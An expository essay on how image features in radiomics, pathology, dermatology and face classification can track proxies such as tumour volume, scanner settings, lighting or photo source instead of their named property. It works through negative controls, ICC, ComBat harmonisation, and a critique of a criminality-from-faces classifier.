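Welch's scrambled scans are a negative control, a test on data from which the target property has been removed. A valid feature should lose its predictive power on such data. How the property is removed matters a lot. Scott's program in *Radiomic Extraction and Analysis for DICOM Images (READII)*, for example, can shuffle the voxels of the whole scan, only those inside the outlined region, or only those outside it.

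| Voxels shuffled | What remains inside the outline | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scan | Size and shape | Becomes nearly proportional to the number of voxels |
| Tumour only | Size, shape and the tumour's own mix of intensities | None |
| Everything except the tumour | The complete tumour | None |

If Welch and colleagues had shuffled only the tumours, every energy value would have been unchanged, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The signature would have kept most of its predictive power, and a defender could have replied that energy measures intensity and the tumour's intensities were all still present. Shuffling the whole scan rules out that defence. Scott's program can also replace voxels with random values from the same range, which destroys the mix of intensities even when it replaces only the tumour's voxels.

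Bianchini, Santinha and colleagues (2020), in *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images*, combined shuffling with a test for correlation with shape. They used a phantom (an artificial object for testing scanners), which was a pelvis-shaped container with four agar gel inserts in which polystyrene balls of 1 to 8 millimetres imitated the texture of tumours. They drew 16 cylindrical regions in four sizes, computed 944 features, and looked for those that had a correlation with shape above 0.8 and also kept much the same values after shuffling. About 10.6% of the features not meant to measure shape correlated strongly with it, and about 3% kept much the same values after shuffling. Nineteen features, or 2.0% of the total, did both. The group recommends excluding these from the start because they provide information about shape and none about texture.

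Neither check would be enough alone. With only four sizes of region, a texture feature could correlate with shape by coincidence. Average brightness is a sound feature, but shuffling inside the outline leaves it unchanged, so surviving the shuffle doesn't prove that a feature is faulty. Even two percent could be a problem because, as the Aerts signature illustrates, a few volume-driven features among hundreds can make up most of the final selection if the selection procedure happens to favour them.

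Pathologists have a simpler version of the test. Models can predict a patient's age, sex and race from a microscope slide, as well as the hospital and scanner it came from, so a model that seems to recognise cancer may be recognising the hospital instead. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) suggests training a model to predict cancer from only the slide's background, the parts with no tissue. The model should do badly, so if it does well, the slides from patients with cancer were prepared differently from the others, and a model trained on complete slides could use the same difference.

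The background-only model learned from the background because it had nothing else to learn from. A model that also sees the tissue might ignore the background completely. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) distinguishes between available signal and signal a model uses in a study of brain tumour scans. The researchers predicted the diagnosis from properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, size in bytes and compression settings, without using any anatomy. The networks they evaluated later could not have used most of these properties, because they received only the decoded pixels, resized to a fixed grid. The test measures how closely the diagnosis correlates with the source of the file. The researchers call the result an upper bound on the signal that the source makes available. It may not be one, since two hospitals could save identical kinds of file and still frame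 the head differently, and the test would miss that difference.

A background can also contain real information about the disease. In a CT scan, the tissue around a tumour may be swollen or displaced, and *Tumor morphology on CT radiomics* (Rostami, Guérendel and colleagues) attributes a tumour's form largely to the local anatomy rather than the type of cancer. If a model still predicts well after the tumour is blanked out, it may be using features specific to a hospital's scans or the tumour's effect on nearby tissue. The glass around a tissue sample is a cleaner control because it contains no tissue.

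Passing a negative control is even weaker evidence, because the control tests only for proxies that survive its particular form of scrambling. If a texture feature predicts no better than chance on shuffled voxels, it depends on the arrangement of the voxels, but that arrangement includes the scanner's noise pattern as well as the tumour's tissue. Researchers can also test the analysis instead of the image. *Inconsistent Partitioning and Unproductive Feature Associations Yield Idealized Radiomic Models* (2023) replaced radiomic features with random numbers to show how associations between features and gene sets can suggest a biological cause where there is none.

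*How Robust Are Prognostic Radiomic Features?* (2026) compares three techniques for selecting features that predict survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. All three selected the patient's age, which doctors already know to be important, and the maximum intensity of the entire T2 image, a type of MRI scan. This maximum isn't specific to the tumour, and the study suggests that it may reflect the hospital, the scanner or some characteristic of the patient. Agreement between the three techniques therefore did not prove that a feature described the tumour.

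The same study has an even plainer example of a misleading name. Some image statistics appeared under two names, one for the enhancing part of the tumour, which lights up after an injection of contrast agent, and one for its dead core. Both versions had identical effects on the predicted death rate because the program had calculated them from the same whole T1 image rather than from the named regions.

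Texture features are also hard to interpret collectively as measures of heterogeneity, or how mixed the tissue is, although people often treat them that way. In the glioblastoma data, higher zone entropy was associated with shorter survival, but other features that should also rise with heterogeneity did not show the same pattern. Evenly dark areas of dead tissue were associated with longer survival, although a larger volume of dead tissue was associated with shorter survival.

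### Images that add something to volume

Some radiomic models measure more than tumour size. *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021) compared several teams' models on the same patients and checked how closely each model's predictions followed tumour volume. The baseline model, built on conventional radiomic features, had a rank correlation with volume of 0.79. A competing model with hand-designed features reached 0.85. Two of the three convolutional networks had lower correlations, though still above 0.5. The best model that used only images had a correlation of 0.22, and it predicted outcomes better than volume did.

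Tumour volume affects survival, so a good model's predictions should correlate with it to some extent. The caption of *FIGURE 3 from Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* places the top models in a region of "low (but nonzero) volume correlation". Two of the challenge's models received volume as a named input, together with information from medical records, and their predictions correlated with volume at less than 0.5. The image-only model, with a correlation of 0.22, learned something besides size, but we don't know what, and it could be another proxy.

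*Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) also checked whether volume explained its results and largely ruled it out. Energy and similar features could reflect the size of a region, so the researchers trained one model on volume alone and others on pixel spacing alone. Volume carried some information about fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, but the full set of features carried considerably more. This is plausible because scarring spreads through the liver and the size of the outlined region has no obvious reason to follow it, whereas a tumour's size is itself a symptom.

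Learned features can have the same problem as hand-written formulas like energy. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) used data from 284 patients with breast cancer to test networks trained on large collections of microscope slides. The best network, UNI2, turns an image into 1,536 numbers, from which the researchers predicted the activity of several groups of genes. For genes typical of an aggressive subtype called basal, the predictions had a correlation of 0.493 with the true activity. Predictions from the proportions of cancer, connective tissue and dead tissue on the slide alone reached 0.469, a difference well within chance (p = 0.77). For genes related to the immune system, UNI2 reached 0.561, compared with 0.518 for 54 features that count cells.

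Someone who named the network's output "basal gene activity" based on the basal result would have no evidence that it measured more than the make-up of the tissue. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the network relies on the make-up of the tissue, because two methods can make equally good predictions from different evidence. Welch and colleagues had a stronger case because they also showed that the individual features rose with volume, and the formulas explain why.

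Proxies may be difficult to avoid because so many image features are correlated. *machine learning helps identifying volume confounding effects* examined 841 features from lung and head and neck scans, and over 80% of them correlated strongly with other features. In such a set, almost any property that predicts survival will correlate with several features, whose names may refer to quite different things.

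### Faces, smiles and criminal convictions

The proxy is harder to identify in the next case than in medicine, where researchers can at least measure a tumour's volume and compare. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defend a study in which they trained classifiers to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. Of these, 730 showed men whom the study classed as criminals, including 330 wanted suspects whose photographs the authorities had published. The other 1,126 came from the internet and showed men from many professions.

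They cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck, removed the background, converted it to grey and scaled it to 80 by 80 pixels. Their best classifier, a convolutional network, was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 61% for answering "non-criminal" every time. They then looked for the parts of the face that best separated the groups and settled on three measurements: the curvature of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle between two lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

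| Measurement, scaled from 0 to 1 | Mean, "criminal" group | Mean, other group | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lip curvature | 0.5809 | 0.4855 | 19.6% larger | 0.65 |
| Distance between eye corners | 0.3887 | 0.4118 | 5.6% smaller | 0.18 |
| Nose–mouth angle | 0.2955 | 0.3860 | 23.4% smaller | 0.72 |

The paper's text swaps the two larger percentages, giving 23.4% for the lip and 19.6% for the angle. The values above are calculated from the means. The percentages also make the differences look larger than they are. Wu and Zhang rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1, so the percentages don't apply to the actual angles or distances. If the angles in the photographs had ranged from 40 to 90 degrees, the group means would have been about 55 and 59 degrees, a difference of less than 8%. The last column divides the difference by the typical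 spread within the groups, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio.

The names of these features describe their geometry accurately, but calling the features structural is a problem. Wu and Zhang were asking whether the physical characteristics of a face correlate with a person's innate traits, and the shape of a man's mouth, unlike his bone structure, changes from one photograph to the next.

A slight smile pulls the corners of the mouth outwards and upwards. Suppose a man's mouth is 50 millimetres wide and its corners lie 35 millimetres below the tip of his nose. The angle between the lines from the tip of his nose to the two corners is then 2 × arctan(25/35), or about 71 degrees. If he smiles so that his mouth widens to 56 millimetres and the corners rise by 3, the angle grows to 2 × arctan(28/32), or about 82 degrees. The smile also stretches his upper lip and flattens its curve, but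 it hardly moves the inner corners of his eyes. So if the non-criminals were smiling slightly more often, they would have larger nose–mouth angles and flatter upper lips on average, which is the pattern the researchers found.

The sizes of the differences also fit the smile explanation. The lip and angle measurements, which change with a smile, differ between the groups by about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, while the eye measurement, which doesn't change, differs by less than a fifth. This isn't decisive, because Wu and Zhang also compared the full distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that don't overlap. The distance was 0.32 for the lip, 0.30 for the eyes and 0.39 for the angle. By this measure the eyes separate the groups almost as well as the lip does, and a smile doesn't obviously explain that.

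Critics suggested that the classifiers might be doing little more than telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for expression and had measured lip curvature on standard identity photographs with neutral faces. The dispute centred on typical faces that they had made by averaging groups of similar photographs. Some Western readers saw a hint of a smile in the non-criminal ones. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues did not, even when prompted, and the researchers suggest that the disagreement may be cultural. But the students and colleagues found the non-criminal faces "somewhat more relaxed", and the researchers acknowledge that they had not controlled for faint differences such as whether a face looks relaxed or strained.

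This concession seems to support most of the critics' case. Their argument requires only that the muscles around the mouth were in a different position, whether or not people would call it a "smile", and a relaxed mouth and a strained one can easily differ by a few millimetres. The researchers themselves judged the photographs "neutral", but faces that look neutral at a glance can still show a clear difference when averaged over hundreds of people.

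The sources of the pictures also gave a good reason to expect different expressions. According to the reply, the pictures of criminals were ordinary government identity portraits, like those on a driving licence, not police mugshots. Most of the others were taken by organisations such as estate agents and law firms for their websites. Officials usually want a plain record of a face, while a company wants its staff to look approachable. Any effect of this on the faces would help a classifier separate the two groups. Critics also pointed out that only some of the men wore white collars. Wu and Zhang answered that the classifiers had seen only the faces, but they apologised for being unable to control for social and economic status, and expected that accuracy would fall if they did.

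In one check for mistakes of this kind before publishing, the researchers retrained the classifiers with random labels on the photographs. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they inferred that the original result could only come from a real difference between the groups. The test does show that the classifiers weren't just memorising photographs. But random labels break the connection between the label and everything else, including the source of the picture. A classifier that recognised only website portraits would also fall to about 50%, so the test doesn't distinguish a difference in faces from a difference in photography.

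Different cameras can leave faint patterns in an image, so Wu and Zhang also added random noise to mask them. When the noise was strong enough to see, the network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the eye and mouth corners lost less accuracy, and the best of them ended at 79.3%. This is decent evidence that camera patterns were not the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out expression, because the noise doesn't remove a smile and the corners of the mouth are among the points.

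*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) shows what can happen when each class comes from its own source. The researchers deliberately took all their images of malignant tumours from one collection and all their tumour-free images from another, then trained two networks on them. On a third collection, the networks were right 50.5% and 52.7% of the time, close to guessing. They labelled almost every image malignant, including over 99% of the real cancers and nearly all the other images. When the researchers mixed the sources within each class, accuracy on the third collection rose to 84.6% and 88.8%. Nobody ran the equivalent test on the face classifiers. That test would have needed photographs of both groups from the same office.

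Wu and Zhang also objected that journalists had misread the 89% figure. They took a crime rate of 0.36%, a detection rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 7%, and used Bayes' rule to find the chance that a man whom the classifier flags is a criminal:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.044

Even by the paper's own figures, only 4.4% of the men flagged would be guilty. The arithmetic is right, but the 7% rate of flagging innocent men comes mainly from website portraits. If the classifier partly responds to the plain look of a government photograph, it would flag far more than 7% of innocent men from their driving licence photographs, and fewer than 4.4% of the men flagged would be guilty.

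## When the same property gives a different value

A feature can track the right property in one set of images and still give a different value for it in the next. Let x be an image, f(x) the value of a feature, and T any change to the image that leaves the target property as it was, such as a dimmer lamp, a new camera or another scanner setting. The feature fails if

f(T(x)) ≠ f(x)

This is a failure of specificity, and it makes thresholds wrong. Suppose a classifier has learned to count a mole as dark when its brightness is below 100, and the clinic then buys a camera whose values are 20% lower. A mole that used to measure 115 now measures 92, so the classifier counts it as dark. If the new camera darkens every picture equally, the moles keep their order of brightness, and lowering the threshold to 80 repairs the classifier. If the light varies from picture to picture, the order changes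 too and no single threshold works.

### Skin tone from a photograph

To find out whether a lesion classifier works equally well on light and dark skin, researchers need each patient's skin tone, which the commonly used collections of lesion photographs don't record. They often estimate it from the pixels with the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L∗ − 50) / b∗)

L∗ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b∗ is the colour's position between blue and yellow. Lighter skin has a higher angle. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* lists skin as "intermediate" from 28 to 41 degrees, "tan" from 10 to 28 and "brown" from −30 to 10.

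A patch of skin with an L∗ of 60 and a b∗ of 15 has an angle of arctan(10/15), or about 34 degrees, which is classed as intermediate. If L∗ is 52 in a darker photograph and b∗ is still 15, the angle is arctan(2/15), or about 8 degrees. The same skin is then classed as brown, two categories darker, with tan in between.

A lamp 28% weaker would be enough to cause this. L∗ is 116 × Y^(1/3) − 16, where Y is the brightness of the skin as a fraction of white, so an L∗ of 60 corresponds to a Y of 0.281 and an L∗ of 52 to 0.201. The weaker lamp would also lower b∗ to about 13.4, but the angle would still be about 8 degrees. The formula doesn't distinguish less light from more melanin, the pigment that the angle is supposed to measure.

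Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, separated the effects of melanin and lighting by using 10,000 computer-generated pictures of skin, each with a known melanin content and one of 18 known lighting conditions. They compared three ways of choosing which pixels to use when calculating the angle. Melanin alone explained between 39% and 50% of the variance in the angle, and adding the lighting condition raised this to about 70%. They describe the two better methods as invariant to lighting, which seems too strong, since lighting still accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in both.

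Lighting affects the angle more for dark skin than for light skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) compared three lighting set-ups for computer-rendered faces. For the darkest class of skin, the median error in the angle was about 11 degrees under the best set-up and 54 under the worst, while for the two lightest classes it hardly changed. The shape of the formula may explain part of this. With b∗ at 15, raising L∗ from 30 to 50 moves the angle by 53 degrees, but raising it from 70 to 90 moves it by only 16, because the arctangent flattens out. Extra light therefore makes dark skin look much lighter on this scale but has little effect on light skin.

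Camera settings have the same effect as lamps. In *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, Burrow, Jakachira and colleagues (2025) photographed the fingers of four volunteers with a phone at several exposure settings. As they raised the exposure, the angle for the same finger went from negative to positive. With the flash and room lights off, the results at one setting agreed well with those from a colorimeter, an instrument that presses against the skin and supplies its own light. But even a good instrument doesn't give a single number for a person's skin tone. The colorimeter measured one volunteer at 14 degrees on the palm side of the index finger and −53 degrees on the back.

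Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, tested how well ordinary photographs agree with such an instrument. They measured L∗ instead of the angle, using photographs of 345 people taken with many different cameras under the same office lighting. L∗ differed by an average of 38 or 39 units between the darkest and lightest photographs of the same person, while the average difference between the Black and White participants was only 13 units. The correlation between L∗ in the photographs and the instrument's reading was 0.45. It rose to 0.78 when they used photographs from a single day and subtracted each camera's average, and to 0.92 with one camera and a correction based on a grey background. The feature can therefore work well, but only under conditions that pictures collected from the web don't meet.

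They also simulated what happens when researchers rely on skin lightness measured from uncontrolled photographs. They generated face recognition scores that depended on age, gender and true skin lightness, but not on race, then used a standard statistical procedure to choose the factors that explained the scores. With the instrument's readings, the procedure included lightness in 97.2% of runs and race in 16.5%. With lightness from the photographs, it included lightness in 29.2% and race in 99.6%. Race was correlated with true lightness and contained no camera error, so it became the better proxy. A researcher using the photographs would have concluded that race mattered and skin tone hardly did, even though the scores had been generated from skin tone and not from race.

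The angle also performs poorly on real clinical photographs. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, cut 920 patches of healthy skin from lesion photographs and used the angle to sort them into the six Fitzpatrick types, which range from very fair to deeply pigmented. The angle matched dermatologists' labels for 22.9% of the patches, whereas labelling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%. A type I patch in shadow was classified as type V, and a type V patch in bright light as type I. Lighting probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun, and Howard and colleagues found that people's self-reported types were only weakly related to measured lightness within each racial group.

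A simple precaution is to look at the pictures. In *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin diagnosis, the researchers planned to use the angle to report accuracy by skin tone. They inspected the images in the "Dark" group and found that many were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself, so they dropped the analysis. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) has a similar example. An automatic rater assigned 150 photographs of one African American man or woman mostly to types I to III, but after colour correction most of the ratings were between III and V.

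### Measuring how stable a feature is

The appearance of a CT scan also depends on settings. A scanner records X-ray measurements from many angles, and a program reconstructs slices from them. The operator chooses the slice thickness and a kernel, a filter that makes the picture sharper or smoother. Sharp kernels show edges better but add fine-grained noise. *Reconstruction-aware radiomics for risk stratification of subsolid pulmonary nodules* warns that this noise may look like heterogeneity in a nodule, a small growth in the lung. A texture feature named "heterogeneity" could then rise because the operator chose a sharper kernel.

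The most direct test is to scan the same patient twice. *Reproducibility of radiomics for deciphering tumor phenotype with imaging* compared 89 features on repeat scans, one reconstructed with a sharp kernel and the other with a smooth one. Tumour diameters, volume and average density agreed closely, but most of the texture features did not. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* found that even volume measurements varied a lot at every setting when the nodules were 3 millimetres wide.

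Repeat scans expose patients to extra radiation, so researchers also scan models of the body, called phantoms. In *The Effect of CT Scan Parameters*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019) placed artificial nodules of known density in a model chest and scanned it ten times. For the denser nodules, 18 of 20 features changed significantly with the radiation dose and 19 with the kernel. The nodules were the same throughout, so differences in the patient can't explain these changes. However, a statistically significant change may still be small, and features may behave differently in tissue than in plastic.

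A cheaper method is to perturb existing scans by computer, for example by shifting the image slightly or adding noise. Whichever method they choose, researchers usually summarise the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance within patients)

The variance within patients is the variation among repeated measurements of the same patient. If a feature has a variance of 9 between patients and 1 within them, the ICC is 0.9. By the usual convention, values above 0.9 are excellent and values below 0.5 are poor. The ICC also depends on which patients are in the study. In a group of more similar patients, with a variance of 1 between them, the same measurement error gives an ICC of 0.5.

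Researchers calculate the coefficient from data as

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

where k is the number of measurements per patient, MSB is k times the variance of the patients' averages, and MSW is the average variance within a patient. Suppose three patients measure 10, 20 and 30 on one scanner and 12, 22 and 32 on another. MSB is 200, MSW is 2 and the ICC is 198/202, or 0.98. That is an excellent score, but every value has moved by 2, and a classifier with a threshold of 21 would change its answer for the second patient.

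Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that this version of the coefficient is misleading when one set of measurements is systematically higher than the other. They recommend also calculating two other versions, one that counts a constant shift as disagreement and one that ignores it. In the example, these are 0.98 and 1, and the small difference between them reveals the shift.

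### Stable features that measure something else

Wang, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment of a CT-based radiomic feature robustness databank for OPC patients*, used perturbation on a large scale. They took CT scans of 1,274 patients with throat cancer from public collections and made 60 altered versions of each. The alterations were random combinations of small shifts, rotations of up to 20 degrees, added noise and slightly deformed tumour outlines. They then calculated the ICC of each feature. (Their printed formula has k + 1 where it should have k − 1, presumably a misprint.)

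Of 1,395 intensity and texture features, 470 had an ICC above 0.9. After a wavelet filter, 11.7% of features reached 0.9, compared with 56.3% after a Laplacian-of-Gaussian filter, which smooths the image before picking out edges and blobs. Shape features, including volume, were the most stable, with ICCs from 0.955 to 0.999. The databank's perturbations imitate a patient lying differently or a doctor drawing a different outline, but not a change of kernel or manufacturer.

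A high ICC does not show whether a feature measures the property it is named after. For example, a patient's hospital number has an ICC of 1 because it is the same at every scan and differs between patients, but it measures nothing about the tumour.

In a more realistic example, Wang and colleagues built models to predict how long patients would live without their cancer progressing, each from five features that had passed a given ICC threshold. They trained the models on patients from one hospital and tested them on patients from two others. The models built without screening for stability had the largest gap between training and outside results, so screening did help. But the smallest gap came from a threshold of 0.5, not 0.9, and all five features in that model were versions of energy, calculated after different filters. Like the energy in the Aerts signature, these probably grow with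 tumour volume, so all five features in the model that changed least between hospitals may have been measuring tumour size.

Features learned by neural networks can be much more stable than hand-written ones. In *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model*, Park, Yadav and colleagues compared the two on 59 lung scans, each reconstructed in six ways, with a smooth, medium or sharp kernel and slices of 1 or 2 millimetres. The learned features were 4,096 numbers that a foundation model, a network trained on a large dataset for use in many later tasks, computed from a cube of the scan around each nodule. The hand-written ones were 92 PyRadiomics features. The researchers measured how closely each feature's values matched those from the medium kernel with 1-millimetre slices, using the concordance correlation coefficient, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls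 when one set of values is shifted or stretched.

| | Foundation model | PyRadiomics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement with the reference, across the other five settings | 0.937 to 0.984 | 0.674 to 0.843 |
| Share of features with an agreement of at least 0.9 | 85.7% to 100% | 38.5% to 59.3% |

The advantage is large, but some quantities are easier to keep stable than others. The cube was 50 millimetres wide, much wider than a typical nodule, so some of the 4,096 numbers may be stable because they describe the surrounding lung or chest wall. *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model from CT* (Aberle, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a published abstract by the same team, adds that the network's features predicted cancer well compared with PyRadiomics, but inconsistently across the six settings. The inconsistency could arise if a classifier gives a lot of weight to the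 few numbers that change between settings. It could also be chance, because only 7 of the 56 nodules with a known outcome were cancers.

### Correcting for the scanner

When unstable features are all that researchers have, they can try to correct the values afterwards. Subtracting each camera's average, as Howard and colleagues did, is a simple correction. ComBat, a method from genetics that is popular in radiomics, also adjusts the spread. In its basic form, it assumes that the value of a feature for patient j at site i is

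y_ij = α + γ_i + δ_i × ε_ij

Here α is the overall average, γ_i is the amount that the site adds, δ_i is the factor by which it stretches the differences between patients, and ε_ij is the patient's own deviation from the average. ComBat estimates γ and δ for each feature and removes them:

corrected value = α + (y_ij − α − γ_i) / δ_i

If the overall average is 50 and a site adds 10 and doubles the spread, ComBat changes a value of 70 from that site to 50 + (70 − 50 − 10)/2, or 55. Estimates of a site's shift and spread are unreliable when the site is small, so ComBat pulls them towards what is typical of the site's other features.

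The weakness of ComBat is that, by default, it removes differences between sites whatever their cause. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners, but one treats mostly advanced cancers, whose texture values really are 10 units higher. ComBat would remove the 10 units as a scanner effect, and information about the disease would be lost. Researchers can supply each patient's disease stage and set ComBat to preserve differences related to it, but this works only if the hospitals' patients overlap in stage. If one hospital has all the advanced cases and the other has all the early ones, no calculation can separate the effect of stage from that of the scanner. Howard and colleagues avoided the problem because each camera had photographed largely the same people.

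Someone also has to decide what counts as a "site". The same scans can be divided by hospital, manufacturer, kernel or slice thickness. In *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026) present a program that uses the data to choose one or more of these variables to correct for, or leaves the features alone if the effects are too small. They included the second option because correcting for a variable that has no effect can create false differences between groups, especially when the groups are unevenly spread across its values.

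They first added artificial scanner effects to real data. The program identified the right setting in 92.9% of the trials that had an effect, and made no correction in 99.2% of those that had none. But they assigned patients to the artificial scanners at random, so disease never differed systematically between scanners. The results therefore don't show how the program handles ComBat's main weakness.

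They then applied it to CT scans of 422 patients with lung cancer. To measure the remaining scanner effects, they checked whether patients with similar feature values came from the expected mix of scanner settings. Averaged over the settings, the test failed for 27.6% of cases before correction. Correcting for the manufacturer, a common choice, reduced this to 17.6%. Correcting for the kernel alone reduced it to 3.2%, almost as good as the 2.1% from correcting for six settings in turn. But 98 of the 422 scans had no kernel on record, and correcting for the kernel requires that record. On breast MRI scans from 980 patients, every method left substantial scanner effects, and none removed much of the effect of magnet strength.

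None of this improved medical predictions. For two-year survival, the area under the curve was between 0.58 and 0.60 whether or not the group corrected the features, and correction made no significant difference for any other outcome. The final models used only 3 to 11 radiomic features each, and the group left shape features uncorrected, so any contribution from tumour size would have stayed the same. Fetisov, Goldgof and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Confounders and Potential Confounders in Computed Tomography Lung Datasets*, report a larger benefit from searching the scans' records for settings that could distort a classifier and controlling for them. Accuracy was 5 to 15% higher on the controlled data. Whether a correction helps probably depends on how closely the scanner settings are related to the disease in a particular dataset.

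### Preparing the images differently

The transformation T can come from a scanner or from a cleaning step that engineers add to help the model. *Virtual-Eyes* (Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior, 2026) describes a program that prepares chest scans for models that predict lung cancer. The program rejects scans that are too short, finds the slices that contain lung tissue, and keeps the longest unbroken run of them, which removes the neck and abdomen. It also limits the range of intensities.

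They tested four models on 153 patients, 36 of whom had cancer. The scores are areas under the curve for whole patients, averaging over each patient's slices where a model scores them separately:

| Model | Background | Original scans | Prepared scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | General radiology | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Merlin | Mainly abdominal CT | 0.507 | 0.567 |
| Sybil | Lung cancer screening | 0.886 | 0.837 |
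| ResNet-18 | Standard image network, tuned on the lung scans | 0.571 | 0.596 |

RAD-DINO improved more, from 0.619 to 0.735, when the patient's score was that of the most suspicious slice. This makes sense because a single odd-looking slice of abdomen can no longer determine the result. Sybil, the specialised model and by far the best of the four, got worse. It detected 20 of the 36 cancers instead of 26 (55.6%, down from 72.2%), and its probabilities became less accurate, but it raised about five fewer false alarms.

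Hoq and colleagues conclude that preparation helps general models and can harm specialised ones, which may have relied on shortcuts such as the scanner table or the anatomy outside the lungs. Shortcuts are possible, but the experiment doesn't establish them. The researchers trained a new final stage for RAD-DINO and Merlin to turn the features into a diagnosis, whereas they gave Sybil the prepared scans without retraining it. Sybil's features could have shifted because the scans no longer looked like the ones it was trained on, even if it had always relied on the lungs. Retraining Sybil on prepared scans would help distinguish the two explanations. If its accuracy recovered, the lost anatomy was probably not essential. ResNet-18 doesn't support the conclusion either, because its score went up, although Hoq and colleagues list it among the models that deteriorated.

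## Why accuracy and confidence do not reveal a wrong feature

Hoq and colleagues could tell that Sybil had got worse because they knew which of their 153 patients had cancer. A clinic with a new classifier may wait months to learn this about its own patients, and until then its staff can monitor only the numbers the classifier computes. During that time there can be a silent failure, in which a feature has stopped tracking its target property, or never tracked it, while those numbers look normal.

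### Two hospitals

Suppose a mole classifier has a single feature, named "irregular border", which is either 1 or 0. The classifier outputs "malignant" when the feature is 1 and "benign" when it is 0, with a confidence score of 90% in both cases. But the feature is actually 1 when the lesion is large, regardless of its border.

In the first hospital, half the lesions are malignant, and 90% of the malignant lesions and 10% of the benign ones are large. Among 1,000 patients, the feature fires for 450 with cancer and 50 without, so the classifier gets 900 patients right. If 90% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones have irregular borders, a classifier using a feature that measured borders would also get 900 right. The stated confidence is accurate too, because 90% of the "malignant" verdicts and 90% of the "benign" verdicts are correct.

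The second hospital catches cancers early. Half the lesions there are malignant, but only 40% of those are large. The feature now fires for 200 patients with cancer and 50 without. The classifier misses 300 cancers and its accuracy falls to 65%, but its confidence is still 90% for every prediction.

The feature's firing rate has fallen from 50% to 25%. Someone who believes the name will conclude that fewer lesions have irregular borders, probably because fewer are malignant. If p is the share of malignant lesions and the feature works as it did in the first hospital, then

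0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.25

This gives a p of 0.1875, or about 19%, when the true share is still 50%. A screening clinic where the share really was 18.75% would produce exactly the same outputs:

| | First hospital | Second hospital | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions that are malignant | 50% | 50% | 18.75% |
| Malignant lesions that are large | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Benign lesions that are large | 10% | 10% | 10% |
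| Firing rate | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Mean stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 65% | 90% |

No calculation based only on the outputs can distinguish the second hospital from the screening clinic. Staff who trust the figure of 19% may even make the classifier's confidence less accurate by adjusting it to match. In the screening clinic, 97.5% of the lesions on which the feature doesn't fire are benign, so raising the confidence of those verdicts from 90% to 97.5% would be correct. In the second hospital, the same adjustment would assign 97.5% confidence to 750 "benign" verdicts, of which 300 are wrong.

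Real hospitals can differ by more than this. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. The models were trained on data from Duke and performed worse on data from elsewhere. The difference in the share of malignant cases is only one of several possible reasons, because the patients also differed in age and, at Emory, in race.

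### What a test set leaves out

A larger test set from the first hospital would only make the 90% estimate more precise. Testing in the second hospital would reveal the problem, but only if doctors also biopsied lesions that the classifier had called benign. If they biopsied just the 250 flagged lesions, they would find 200 cancers. The share of correct flags would have fallen from 90% to 80%, which looks like a mild decline, and the figures would omit the 300 missed cancers.

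The first hospital's images can reveal that the feature measures size instead of borders, but only if someone thinks to split them by size as well as diagnosis. The classifier is right about every large malignant lesion and every small benign one, and wrong about every small malignant lesion and every large benign one. If the feature measured borders, and borders were unrelated to size among lesions with the same diagnosis, accuracy would be 90% in all four groups.

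In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), Singla, Nushi and colleagues partly automated the search for such groups. Their program searches the features of a second network for values that go along with errors in the classifier. For photographs of purses, the classifier's error rate was 31% overall and 42% when one feature was low. The photographs with low values accounted for 64% of the errors. The researchers concluded from example images and heatmaps that the feature responded to buckles. With this method, people don't have to guess the groups in advance, but they need correct class labels, and the explanation of the errors depends on their having named the second network's feature correctly.

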